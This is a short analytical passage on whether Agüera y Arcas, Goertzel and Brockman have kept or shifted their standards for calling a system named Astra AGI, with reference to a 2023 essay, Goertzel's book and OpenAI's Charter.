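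Agüera y Arcas has a low standard for AGI. Critics may think it is too low, but he has not changed it, so they can't say he lowered it to include Astra. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and skill as separate. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely express themselves.

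It is less clear whether Goertzel has changed his standard. He has used Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that matched Goertzel's abilities and worked faster would more than meet many definitions of human-level AI. But in the book for which he adopted the term "AGI", an AGI had to deal with problems unknown when it was created. If that is what he means by a creative spark, he is still applying his old standard.

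Brockman's claim can't be tested this way because he gave no standard to compare with an earlier one. He could have used the public definition in OpenAI's Charter, which Willison found had not changed since at least March 2019.
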